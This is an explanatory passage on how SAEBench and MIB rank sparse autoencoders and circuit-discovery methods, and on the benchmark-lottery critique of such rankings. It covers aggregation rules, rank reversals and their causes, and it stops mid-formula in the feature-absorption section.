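# Benchmark lottery effects in rankings of sparse autoencoders and circuit-discovery methods

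## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the two benchmarks that rank them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, based on the numbers it computes along the way. Two of its widely used tools are the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal state of a language model into simpler parts, and circuit discovery, which identifies the components of a model that carry out a particular task. Both come in many competing versions, and in 2025 two groups of researchers published benchmarks for comparing them. SAEBench compares sparse autoencoders, while the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-discovery methods and methods that locate concepts inside a model. Such rankings are open to the benchmark-lottery critique, which argues that the choice of tasks and the rule for combining scores can determine which method ranks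 first.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs read from a running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it. An internal activation is the value of one vector at one point in the model for one token. When a model processes "Paris", the activation halfway through the layers may encode that Paris is a city, that it is in France and that people there speak French. The vector has no labels showing which numbers encode which fact, and several facts can share the same numbers.

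A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to pull these apart. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

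$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The $W$ terms are learned weight matrices and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of $h$ can be exactly zero. Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. The copy $\hat{x}$ is therefore a learned offset plus the directions of the active latents, each scaled by how strongly its latent is active.

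Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums the latents' activations and multiplies the total by a coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero and makes the copy worse. Training also keeps the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty without changing the copy by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the columns to match.

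Dictionary size, also called width, is the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders in SAEBench have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, 0.5% of the dictionary is active on a typical token. The loss above uses the sum of activations instead of L0, because L0 is based on a count that changes in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Some sparse autoencoder designs, called architectures, control the count directly. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.

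Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope that any one token involves only a few of the many concepts a model knows, so that a sparse description will settle on directions that match concepts. The loss cannot confirm this, and nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses to check an autoencoder against. In an extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstruction perfect, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it. Researchers do have labelled text for a few concepts, such as the language of a document or the profession of the person in a biography, but these cover a tiny part of what a model represents. Every practical measure of an autoencoder's quality is therefore a proxy, so the choice of measure matters a great deal to a ranking.

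### Circuits and activation patching

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one place, while a circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out some task from input to output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Since a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 that is often used in such studies, has 32,491 edges. A good circuit keeps few of them and still behaves like the whole model on the task.

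Researchers use activation patching to test whether an edge matters. They start with a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A metric measures the contrast, here as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. The researchers run the model on both inputs and store the activations. They then run it on the clean input again, but replace the activation travelling along one edge with its value from the corrupted run. If the metric drops, that edge was carrying information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

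The same operation tests a whole circuit. Let $i_e$ be 1 for an edge $e$ inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted input. Each node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

This is the same as running the model on the clean input if the circuit contains every edge, and on the corrupted input if it contains none. A circuit with only some of the edges is more faithful the more of the original behaviour it preserves.

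Swapping in values from a paired input is one form of ablation, which means replacing an internal activation to see what depends on it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list other common forms: replacing the activation with zero, with its average over the task's inputs, or with its value on a randomly drawn input. They add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. The replacement value matters because an ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information, as intended, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, zero may be a value the activation never takes in normal use, and later layers may then break down for reasons unrelated to the task. A paired input that shares most of its words with the original reduces that danger, but someone has to devise suitable pairs for each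 new task.

### Methods for discovering circuits

Patching edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each edge, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Most of the methods that MIB ranks are faster substitutes for this procedure.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with a linear estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, the same approximation that predicts a curve's height a short way off from its slope here. Let $L$ be a loss built from the task metric. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

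$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

An edge's score is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to $v$'s input, with the slope measured on the clean input. Scoring every edge takes one run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients. The researcher then sorts the edges by score and keeps as many as the circuit should contain.

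EAP is faster than exact patching but less accurate. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes Python documentation strings and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP relies on the metric's slope at the clean activation, so it can be wrong when the metric curves between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted activation is 0, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the slope at the clean activation is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

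Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, an earlier technique for finding which input words or pixels matter to a prediction. It measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages the results. In the toy case, five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1. Hanna and colleagues also chose five steps for real models, after trying between 2 and 50.

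The method has two versions, which MIB's tables list separately. EAP-IG-inputs, from Hanna and colleagues, blends the token embeddings of the two inputs and runs the rest of the model on the result. EAP-IG-activations, which Samuel Marks and colleagues developed for circuits made of sparse-autoencoder latents, blends the internal activations instead. It must blend one layer at a time, because changing one layer affects those after it, so the number of runs grows with the model's depth. A 12-layer model with five steps needs about sixty runs instead of five.

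All these scores treat each edge as if the others stayed intact, whereas a circuit test removes thousands of edges together. Mask learning scores the edges jointly. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edge's normal signal gets through, and trains all the numbers at once. Like a sparse autoencoder's objective, the training objective has two terms, one for how far the ablated model's predictions drift from the original's and one that penalizes keeping many edges. *MIB*'s example is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson. For each edge, UGS learns an estimate $\theta$ of the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. On each training step it leaves the edge fully on, switches it fully off, or draws a value in between at random. The in-between draw has probability $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is largest when $\theta$ is one half, so UGS partially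 ablates an edge most often when the estimate is most uncertain. After training, $\theta$ serves as the edge's importance score. UGS needs so much memory that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, could not fit it on an 80-gigabyte GPU for their larger models.

### SAEBench

By late 2024 researchers had proposed many improved sparse autoencoders, and most of the papers relied on one kind of evidence, better reconstruction at a given sparsity. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a beta version of *SAEBench* that December, they asked, "how well do any of these improvements actually work?" Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 with retrained autoencoders, another architecture and another metric.

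The benchmark has eight metrics, which fall into four groups:

- **Reconstruction.** Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's copy takes the place of the real activation.
- **Interpretability.** In automated interpretability, a second language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to guess which passages activate that latent.
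- **Concept detection.** Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a handful, can identify a labelled concept. Feature absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept has gaps that more specific latents fill.
- **Disentanglement.** Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, unlearning and RAVEL (a test on facts about cities and Nobel laureates) all change or delete selected latents and check whether the intended concept changes and others stay put.

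Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 autoencoders to run the metrics on. These cover seven architectures: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. Each comes in the three dictionary sizes and at six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. The activations come from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every autoencoder was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate, so differences in score should come almost entirely from the architecture. L0 is matched less closely, because architectures that rely on a sparsity penalty cannot set it exactly, and some miss the target.

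Karvonen and colleagues wanted a benchmark fast enough for routine use while designing an autoencoder. The full set of metrics takes about 110 minutes for one 16,000-latent autoencoder on a consumer graphics card, after a one-time setup of two and a half hours. They chose not to give an overall score because the metrics differ in scale and noise, and users want different things from an autoencoder, so any single score would depend on arbitrary weights.

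### MIB

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, addresses the wider question of whether new methods in mechanistic interpretability are real advances on the old ones. Papers in the field tended to test a new method on one or two tasks and one or two models, with measures the researchers chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues fix the tasks, models, paired inputs and scores. They acknowledge that this involves a judgement, writing that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important".

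The benchmark has two tracks. The circuit track accepts any method that can score a model's edges or nodes. It builds circuits at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and measures how faithful each one is. Two scores summarise the results: CPR for circuits that keep performance high, and CMD for circuits that closely match the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues themselves ran methods including EAP, both forms of EAP-IG, exact patching and UGS, along with random circuits as a check.

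The tasks include indirect object identification and arithmetic, which circuit researchers have long studied. Mueller and colleagues added the multiple-choice tasks because there had been little or no circuit research on them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models in the circuit track | Examples (training / validation / private test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Supply "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 10,000 / 10,000 / 1,000 |
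| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 8B | Addition 34,400 / 4,920 / 1,000; subtraction 17,400 / 2,484 / 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | Pick the letter of an object's colour, which the question itself states | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 110 / 50 / 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), Easy | Answer school science questions | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 2,251 / 570 / 1,188 |
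| ARC, Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same kind | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,119 / 299 / 586 |

The gaps in the third column are deliberate. MIB omits GPT-2 small from the multiple-choice task because it answers only 6% of the questions correctly, and there is little sense in looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model lacks. It omits Gemma and Qwen from arithmetic because they split numbers into separate digits. That leaves eleven pairings of model and task. The published results have a twelfth column for a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to carry out IOI by a known circuit. This is the only case in MIB where a discovered circuit can be checked against the correct one.

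In the causal-variable track, a method must locate a single concept rather than a whole circuit. Each task starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. For addition, one step might be a variable that records whether to carry a one, and the method must identify where in an activation that variable is stored. Mueller and colleagues then give the model 17 + 25, which involves a carry, and replace the values at the proposed location with those from 30 + 47, which does not. If the location holds the carry variable, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score on most tasks is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result. The track also includes a version of RAVEL restricted to cities.

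MIB includes sparse autoencoders here as one of several ways to divide an activation into parts. It compares them with the plain entries of the vector, with principal component analysis (a classical statistical technique that finds the directions of greatest variation), and with distributed alignment search, which learns directions for a variable, guided by the hypothesis. SAEBench ranks only autoencoders, though its charts show principal component analysis as a reference line. Its results can therefore favour one architecture over another, but they do not show whether a researcher would do better with a different kind of tool. Mueller and colleagues also describe SAEBench as much narrower in the methods it can evaluate.

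Each MIB track has a public leaderboard that anyone may enter. Researchers develop a method on the public data, then upload their circuits, or the code and learned weights that locate a variable, for scoring on a hidden test set. For IOI, the hidden set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public test data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on this system. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods in the circuit track and two in the causal-variable track. The leaderboard stayed open afterwards. Unlike SAEBench, it shows overall averages for each method, and it recalculates them when a visitor filters the table by model or task.

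## The benchmark-lottery critique and how to test a ranking for it

A rank reversal occurs when a change in the evaluation, such as filtering a leaderboard by task, swaps the order of two methods even though the methods stay the same. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that reversals are common enough in machine learning to undermine many claims that one method beats another. Their paper is four years older than SAEBench and MIB, but its central test needs only a table of scores, so it works equally well on a ranking of sparse autoencoders or circuit-discovery methods.

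### How a benchmark can pick the winner

In a benchmark lottery, a method succeeds because it suits the tests its field happens to use. The name builds on the earlier "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software. Dehghani and colleagues describe four ways a benchmark lottery can arise.

The most direct problem is task selection bias. A benchmark suite contains only a few of the many tasks its designers could have chosen, and a different selection may have a different winner. Averaging the scores also favours methods that do fairly well on every task over a method that excels at one, because a single bad score can greatly lower a method's mean. Yet a user may need the method for only that one task.

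Community bias then keeps the same benchmarks in use. Reviewers ask for results on well-known benchmarks, authors supply them, and the benchmarks become better known. Dehghani and colleagues found that all papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models used GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. That suits Transformers, the standard design for language models, because they can attend to all the pieces at once. Another equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs.

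A benchmark also changes as people use it, so the date of an entry matters. Entrants to GLUE learned that training first on one of its large datasets raises scores on two smaller ones, and this became standard practice. A new method that cannot use such tricks starts at a disadvantage. Later researchers can also learn about the test set from published scores and fit their methods to it, deliberately or not. The evidence on whether this fitting matters is mixed, and Dehghani and colleagues cite studies of image classification and Kaggle competitions that found little harm.

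Fields without an agreed benchmark have the opposite problem, since researchers can choose an evaluation that suits their method. Papers on recommender systems use different datasets, test splits and metrics, and in one case changing the metric changed the ranking of the same methods. Papers on Atari game-playing used either 49 or 57 games, with different rules for when a game ends. Circuit discovery had much the same problem before MIB. A shared benchmark removes that freedom, but the designers' choice of tasks then affects everyone's results.

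### Re-averaging SuperGLUE

To measure task selection bias, Dehghani and colleagues used SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that include answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and working out which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). They took existing scores for about 55 models, mostly Transformer variants. For each combination of tasks, they averaged each model's scores on those tasks and ranked the models by that average.

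There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, and six different models rank first across the 70 resulting rankings. Almost 60 of the 70 subsets give a different order for the top three, and the same is true of the top five.

For ten of the models, a benchmark designer could easily have produced a different winner by choosing different tasks. The Universal Transformer ranks first on WSC alone, a mixture-of-experts model on a word-meaning task alone, and a model with an adaptive output layer on BoolQ combined with a small inference task. The Switch Transformer ranks first when all eight tasks are included. But two models built on convolutions and one called Transparent Attention did not reach the top five in any of the combinations shown. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that such suites are good at filtering out models that do poorly on most tasks.

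The counts need careful interpretation because many of the 55 models differ only in details such as the activation function. Some are probably close to tied, and an exact order of three or five models changes whenever two of them swap places. The test treats a gap of a hundredth of a point the same as a gap of ten points, and it doesn't estimate how much a score would change if the same model were retrained. It shows that the ranking depends on the tasks, but not why.

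In a smaller suite, each task makes up more of the average. Long Range Arena compares versions of the Transformer designed for long inputs. BigBird has the best average over the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues tabulate, although it wins none of them. Removing the path-tracing task puts the ordinary Transformer first, and removing ListOps, which involves evaluating nested lists of operations, puts the Sparse Transformer first. Removing either text classification or retrieval leaves BigBird first. MIB's circuit track also has five tasks, and anyone can run the same check on its published scores.

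### Testing a ranking step by step

The test starts with a table of scores, with one row for each method and one column for each task or metric. Columns where lower is better, such as MIB's CMD, need their signs reversed. The table below shows invented scores for three methods on three tasks, with each method's rank on a task in brackets.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
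|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 (1) | 0.60 (3) | 0.61 (2) | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.65 (2) | 0.64 (1) | 0.63 (1) | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.60 (3) | 0.62 (2) | 0.55 (3) | 0.59 | 2.67 |

The next step is to re-rank the methods on subsets of the columns. With $n$ columns there are $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, which is 7 here, 255 for SAEBench's eight metrics and 2,047 for MIB's eleven pairings of model and task. A computer can rank the methods on all of them in moments. By mean score, A wins four of the seven subsets, B wins three and C wins none. The leave-one-out subsets, which drop a single column, are the most useful to examine individually. A still wins when either Task 2 or Task 3 is dropped, but B leads by 0.635 to 0.605 when Task 1 is dropped, so A's overall win depends on Task 1.

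Columns are often related, so it makes sense to drop related columns together as well as singly, to see whether the result depends on the whole group. For example, two tasks in one image benchmark that Dehghani and colleagues studied use the same pictures, so the average counts those pictures twice. MIB has several columns for one task on different language models.

Then change the aggregation, the rule that turns the score table into one ranking. Three rules cover most of the ground:

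- **Mean score** averages each method's scores. A wins.
- **Mean rank** averages its positions. B wins.
- **Pairwise majority** puts one method above another if it scores higher on more tasks. B beats A on two tasks out of three and C on all three, so B wins.

If a method has no score on the hardest task, its mean covers an easier set of tasks than its rivals' means do. The simplest remedy is to compare methods only on tasks they share, which pairwise majority can do separately for each pair. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, deleted scores at random from the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards and re-ranked the systems. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a system beats by majority minus how many beat it, kept the top seven closest to their original order.

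The last step is to summarise the rankings. Counting the different winners is the easiest summary, and it matters most to someone who will pick only one method. Kendall's tau covers the whole list. Given two rankings of $m$ methods, let $N_c$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $N_d$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{m(m-1)/2}$$

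The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy table, mean score gives the order A, B, C and mean rank gives B, A, C. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$. The share of reversed pairs, $(1-\tau)/2$, is often easier to picture. Dehghani and colleagues found an average tau of 0.648 between a single SuperGLUE task and the full eight-task score, so about 18% of pairs swap.

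There is no natural cut-off for a stable ranking. *Benchmark^2* (2026) resamples a benchmark's test items 100 times, averages tau over all pairs of the resulting rankings, and calls anything above 0.7 high. With ten methods, two rankings can have a tau above 0.7 and still disagree on the order of 6 of the 45 pairs, including the top two. Tau weights swaps at the top and bottom equally, so a report should also give the count of winners.

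*UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which ranks AI agents at building 3D games, includes a test of this kind. When the tasks were resampled 100,000 times, the leading group stayed stable, but the order within it varied. Four ways of giving partial credit produced nearly the same ranking of 32 agent configurations, with correlations of at least 0.978, while all-or-nothing scoring lowered the correlation to 0.828 and kept only three of the original top five. The paper cautions that a ranking can hold up under every change of averaging rule even when the tasks measure the wrong thing.

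### Results from social choice theory

Mean score and mean rank disagree in the toy table because the mean score counts all 0.30 of A's lead on Task 1, while the mean rank counts it as one place. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. It calls a benchmark cardinal if it combines scores and ordinal if it combines only rankings.

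Cardinal rules treat a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another. If every task in the toy table is rescaled so that its worst method gets 0 and its best gets 1, B's mean becomes 0.71 and A's becomes 0.58, although no method's rank on any task has changed. On a few Atari games, agents outscore humans by orders of magnitude, and these games dominate the mean. Many researchers switched to the median for that reason, but Dehghani and colleagues found that the mean and median rank the methods differently.

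Ordinal rules avoid the problem of units, but the order of two methods can then depend on which others are in the table. Suppose we add three methods to the toy comparison, all scoring between B and A on Task 1 and below all the existing methods on the other tasks. B falls from second to fifth on Task 1, and its mean rank worsens to 2.33. A stays at 2.00 and takes the lead, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. This can happen when a table lists several variants of one method.

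This also happens on real leaderboards. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, separately for each subject of the exam-style benchmark MMLU. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding Llama 2, a less accurate model, reversed their order. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

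Under pairwise majority, adding or removing other methods can't change how A compares with B, because the comparison involves only those two. But pairwise majority may produce no ranking at all. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, which forms a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. Cycles can therefore occur in most subjects, but this count doesn't measure how often a typical choice of metrics produces one. They also identify conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be ordered along a line so that each metric has one peak and falls away on both sides. All 57 subjects met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried.

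No ordinal rule avoids these problems entirely. Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It implies that, with at least three tasks and three models, no ordinal rule can produce a full ranking for every possible pattern of task rankings and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that no single task always determines the final ranking, that X ranks above Y whenever every task puts X above Y, and that the order of X and Y does not depend on any other model.

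The choice of rule therefore depends on which weakness is easier to accept. HELM, a large suite for language models, first used the mean win rate because its tasks have different metrics. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as mean rank. HELM's 2025 version switched to the mean score, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the table. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, offer a reason to prefer the win rate. They calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top, assuming that training produces a perfect score. For the median model, it takes 13 tasks under the mean score and 22 under the mean win rate.

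The choice of aggregation rule affects some leaderboards more than others, and some places on a leaderboard more than others. When Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE, all the rules they compared with the mean score agreed on first place. Agreement was weak further down the list, where tau against the mean score was 0.41 for the Borda count, which is equivalent to mean rank, and 0.23 for Copeland's rule. On SuperGLUE the two figures were 0.24 and 0.08, and Copeland's rule put the human baseline first, ahead of the system with the best mean score.

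Zhang and Hardt also found that rankings were less stable in suites with more diverse tasks. Their diversity score is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings look random. They measured sensitivity as the largest change they could cause in the final ranking without changing the ranking on any task. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task and so reduces its weight in the average. For ordinal benchmarks, they added weaker models to the table. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones.

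SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs reversed. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common-sense questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs reversed. Zhang and Hardt call the share of reversed pairs tau, so in their paper 0 means perfect agreement. Both percentages are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most damaging change and could cut a task's influence to a hundredth or less. Even so, SuperGLUE produced six winners from subsets of four tasks, although it is near the stable end of the scale. SAEBench's metrics are probably nearer the unstable end, because its designers chose them to capture different qualities.

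### Four causes of a rank reversal

The link between diversity and instability also suggests an objection to the lottery critique. A varied suite should produce reversals, because users can learn from them which method suits which job. If every task ranked the methods the same way, one task would be enough. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) takes this view of TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from spreadsheet-like data. TabArena's leaderboard has five different overall scores for 27 models, and the paper argues that such aggregates overlook models with strengths that no other model can replace.

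The objection applies to some reversals but not others, and counting winners does not show which. None of these papers sorts reversals by cause, so the classification below is this report's own. A reversal can come from noise, an invalid metric, a real trade-off or arbitrary weights, and different evidence points to each.

It is best to check for noise first, because the other causes are hard to diagnose until it has been ruled out. Noise is the likely cause if two methods also swap places when the same evaluation is repeated with new random seeds or new test examples. The gap between them is then small compared with the spread across repeats, which has to be measured separately for each metric. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports a comparable case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix software bugs. Stricter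 tests showed that, for the median agent, 17.7% of the fixes that had passed were wrong. Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 untied pairs of neighbours among the top 30 agents. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, which suggests that the order of neighbours was noise and that the reversals need not be due to the faulty tests. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting tiers of methods that the data cannot separate, instead of individual ranks.

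More test examples help only with the noise that comes from having few examples. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied rankings of language models that work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. They define reliability as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the first variance covers differences that should persist under new conditions and the second covers variation that can change the order for reasons irrelevant to the claim. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because much of the uncertainty came from having tried only two or three scaffolds. Similarly, a thousand extra prompts on one language model cannot show whether a ranking of autoencoders holds on another.

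An invalid metric measures something other than the quality it is named after. Its score may change with an irrelevant detail, or it may give the wrong answer in a case with ground truth, such as the small transformer with a known circuit in MIB. Correcting the metric should also shift the ranking in a way that random changes of the same size do not. By this standard, SWE-bench Verified's tests had a validity problem, though at a coarser level than the order of adjacent agents. After the correction, the number of agents that Dong and colleagues could not separate from the leader fell from 23 to 5. A reversal caused by an invalid metric is not evidence about the methods, and the remedy is to repair or remove that metric's column.

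In a real trade-off, two methods are better at different things, so the reversal in their ranking should persist with new seeds and new examples, and recur on other tasks that require the same ability. Dehghani and colleagues tested 32 image models on 19 tasks in three categories, and each category had a different winner. The categories can explain only part of the disagreement between tasks, because 12 different models won at least one task. If a single model were best at each kind of task, there would be about three winners.

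Whether a real difference between tasks matters also depends on the claim. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of model-scaffold pairs had reliabilities of 0.935 or above, while rankings of models alone had reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. A model's unusually good performance with one scaffold is useful to someone who will deploy that pair, but it adds error to an overall comparison of models. Similarly, an autoencoder's special strength on one metric is a reason to use it for that purpose, but weak evidence that its architecture is better in general. A real trade-off is best reported with a separate ranking for each use.

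If every cell of the table stays the same and the order changes only because the cells are combined differently, the cause is arbitrary weights. These weights can be implicit, entering through the units of a metric, as in the rescaled toy table, or through the number of columns that measure nearly the same thing. Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on accuracy, computing use and social bias. DeBERTa was the most accurate but needed more computing than the others, which is a real trade-off. They measured computing use with four closely related quantities for each task: power, running time, GPU use and carbon emissions. Counting every column equally therefore gave computing use the most weight, which favored two small models that used little computing. When they weighted the three qualities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, DistilBERT won, but ALBERT won when they first ranked the models within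 each quality and then combined those rankings with the same weights.

One way to handle arbitrary weights is to check which methods could win under at least one choice of weights. Rofin and colleagues show that finding task weights under which a given system beats or ties every other system in pairwise comparisons is a simple linear problem. On SuperGLUE, 10 of 22 systems can win in this sense. T5, for example, wins if BoolQ and a reading-comprehension task each get half the weight. The other 12 cannot win under any weights, so a user can drop them before deciding which tasks matter. For each of the 10, the weights it needs to win show which tasks a user would have to care about to prefer it.

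## Choosing metrics for comparing sparse autoencoders

SAEBench uses eight metrics because reconstruction can improve while other useful qualities get worse. The best architecture depends on the metric. At the largest dictionary size, Matryoshka autoencoders lead on most tests of whether latents match concepts, but four other designs reconstruct activations better at low L0.

### What each metric computes

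Loss recovered compares three runs of the language model. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss when it predicts the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the autoencoder's copy replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A perfect copy of the activation scores 1, and a copy no better than zeros scores 0. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a public results page for one 16,000-latent autoencoder, lists a normal loss of 2.94, a loss of 3.05 with the autoencoder and a loss of 12.44 with zeros. The score is therefore (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 0.99. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that decent autoencoders score close to 1. Here, a further 0.1 of loss would lower the score by only about 0.01.

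In automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each latent and then tests the description. The test uses 14 shuffled passages, ten chosen at random and four that activate the latent. The score is the model's accuracy at telling the two kinds apart, measured on a sample of 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "not active" would be right about 71% of the time, so the useful part of the scale runs from roughly 71% to 100%.

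The k-sparse probing metric uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five labelled datasets, such as deciding whether a product review is positive. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over each text, select the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a simple classifier on those $k$ averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The main results use $k = 1$, which favours an autoencoder that represents a concept in one latent over one that spreads it across several.

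Feature absorption can occur when an autoencoder has one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the token "short". Both should activate on "short", but activating only one is sparser, so training can build the S direction into the "short" latent. The general latent then stops activating on that token. A researcher who interprets the general latent as "starts with S" will be wrong about an unpredictable set of words.

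To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the language model's own activations for each first letter, which gives a direction $p$ for that letter. They use sparse probing to find the autoencoder's main latents for the letter. The best single latent always counts, and further latents count if each one improves the classification by more than a set margin. Each active latent contributes its activation times the component of its direction along $p$. Let $C_{\text{main}}$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $C_{\text{abs}}$ the total from other latents that point the same way. On tokens where the classifier is right but the main latents supply less of $p$ than the activation contains, the score is

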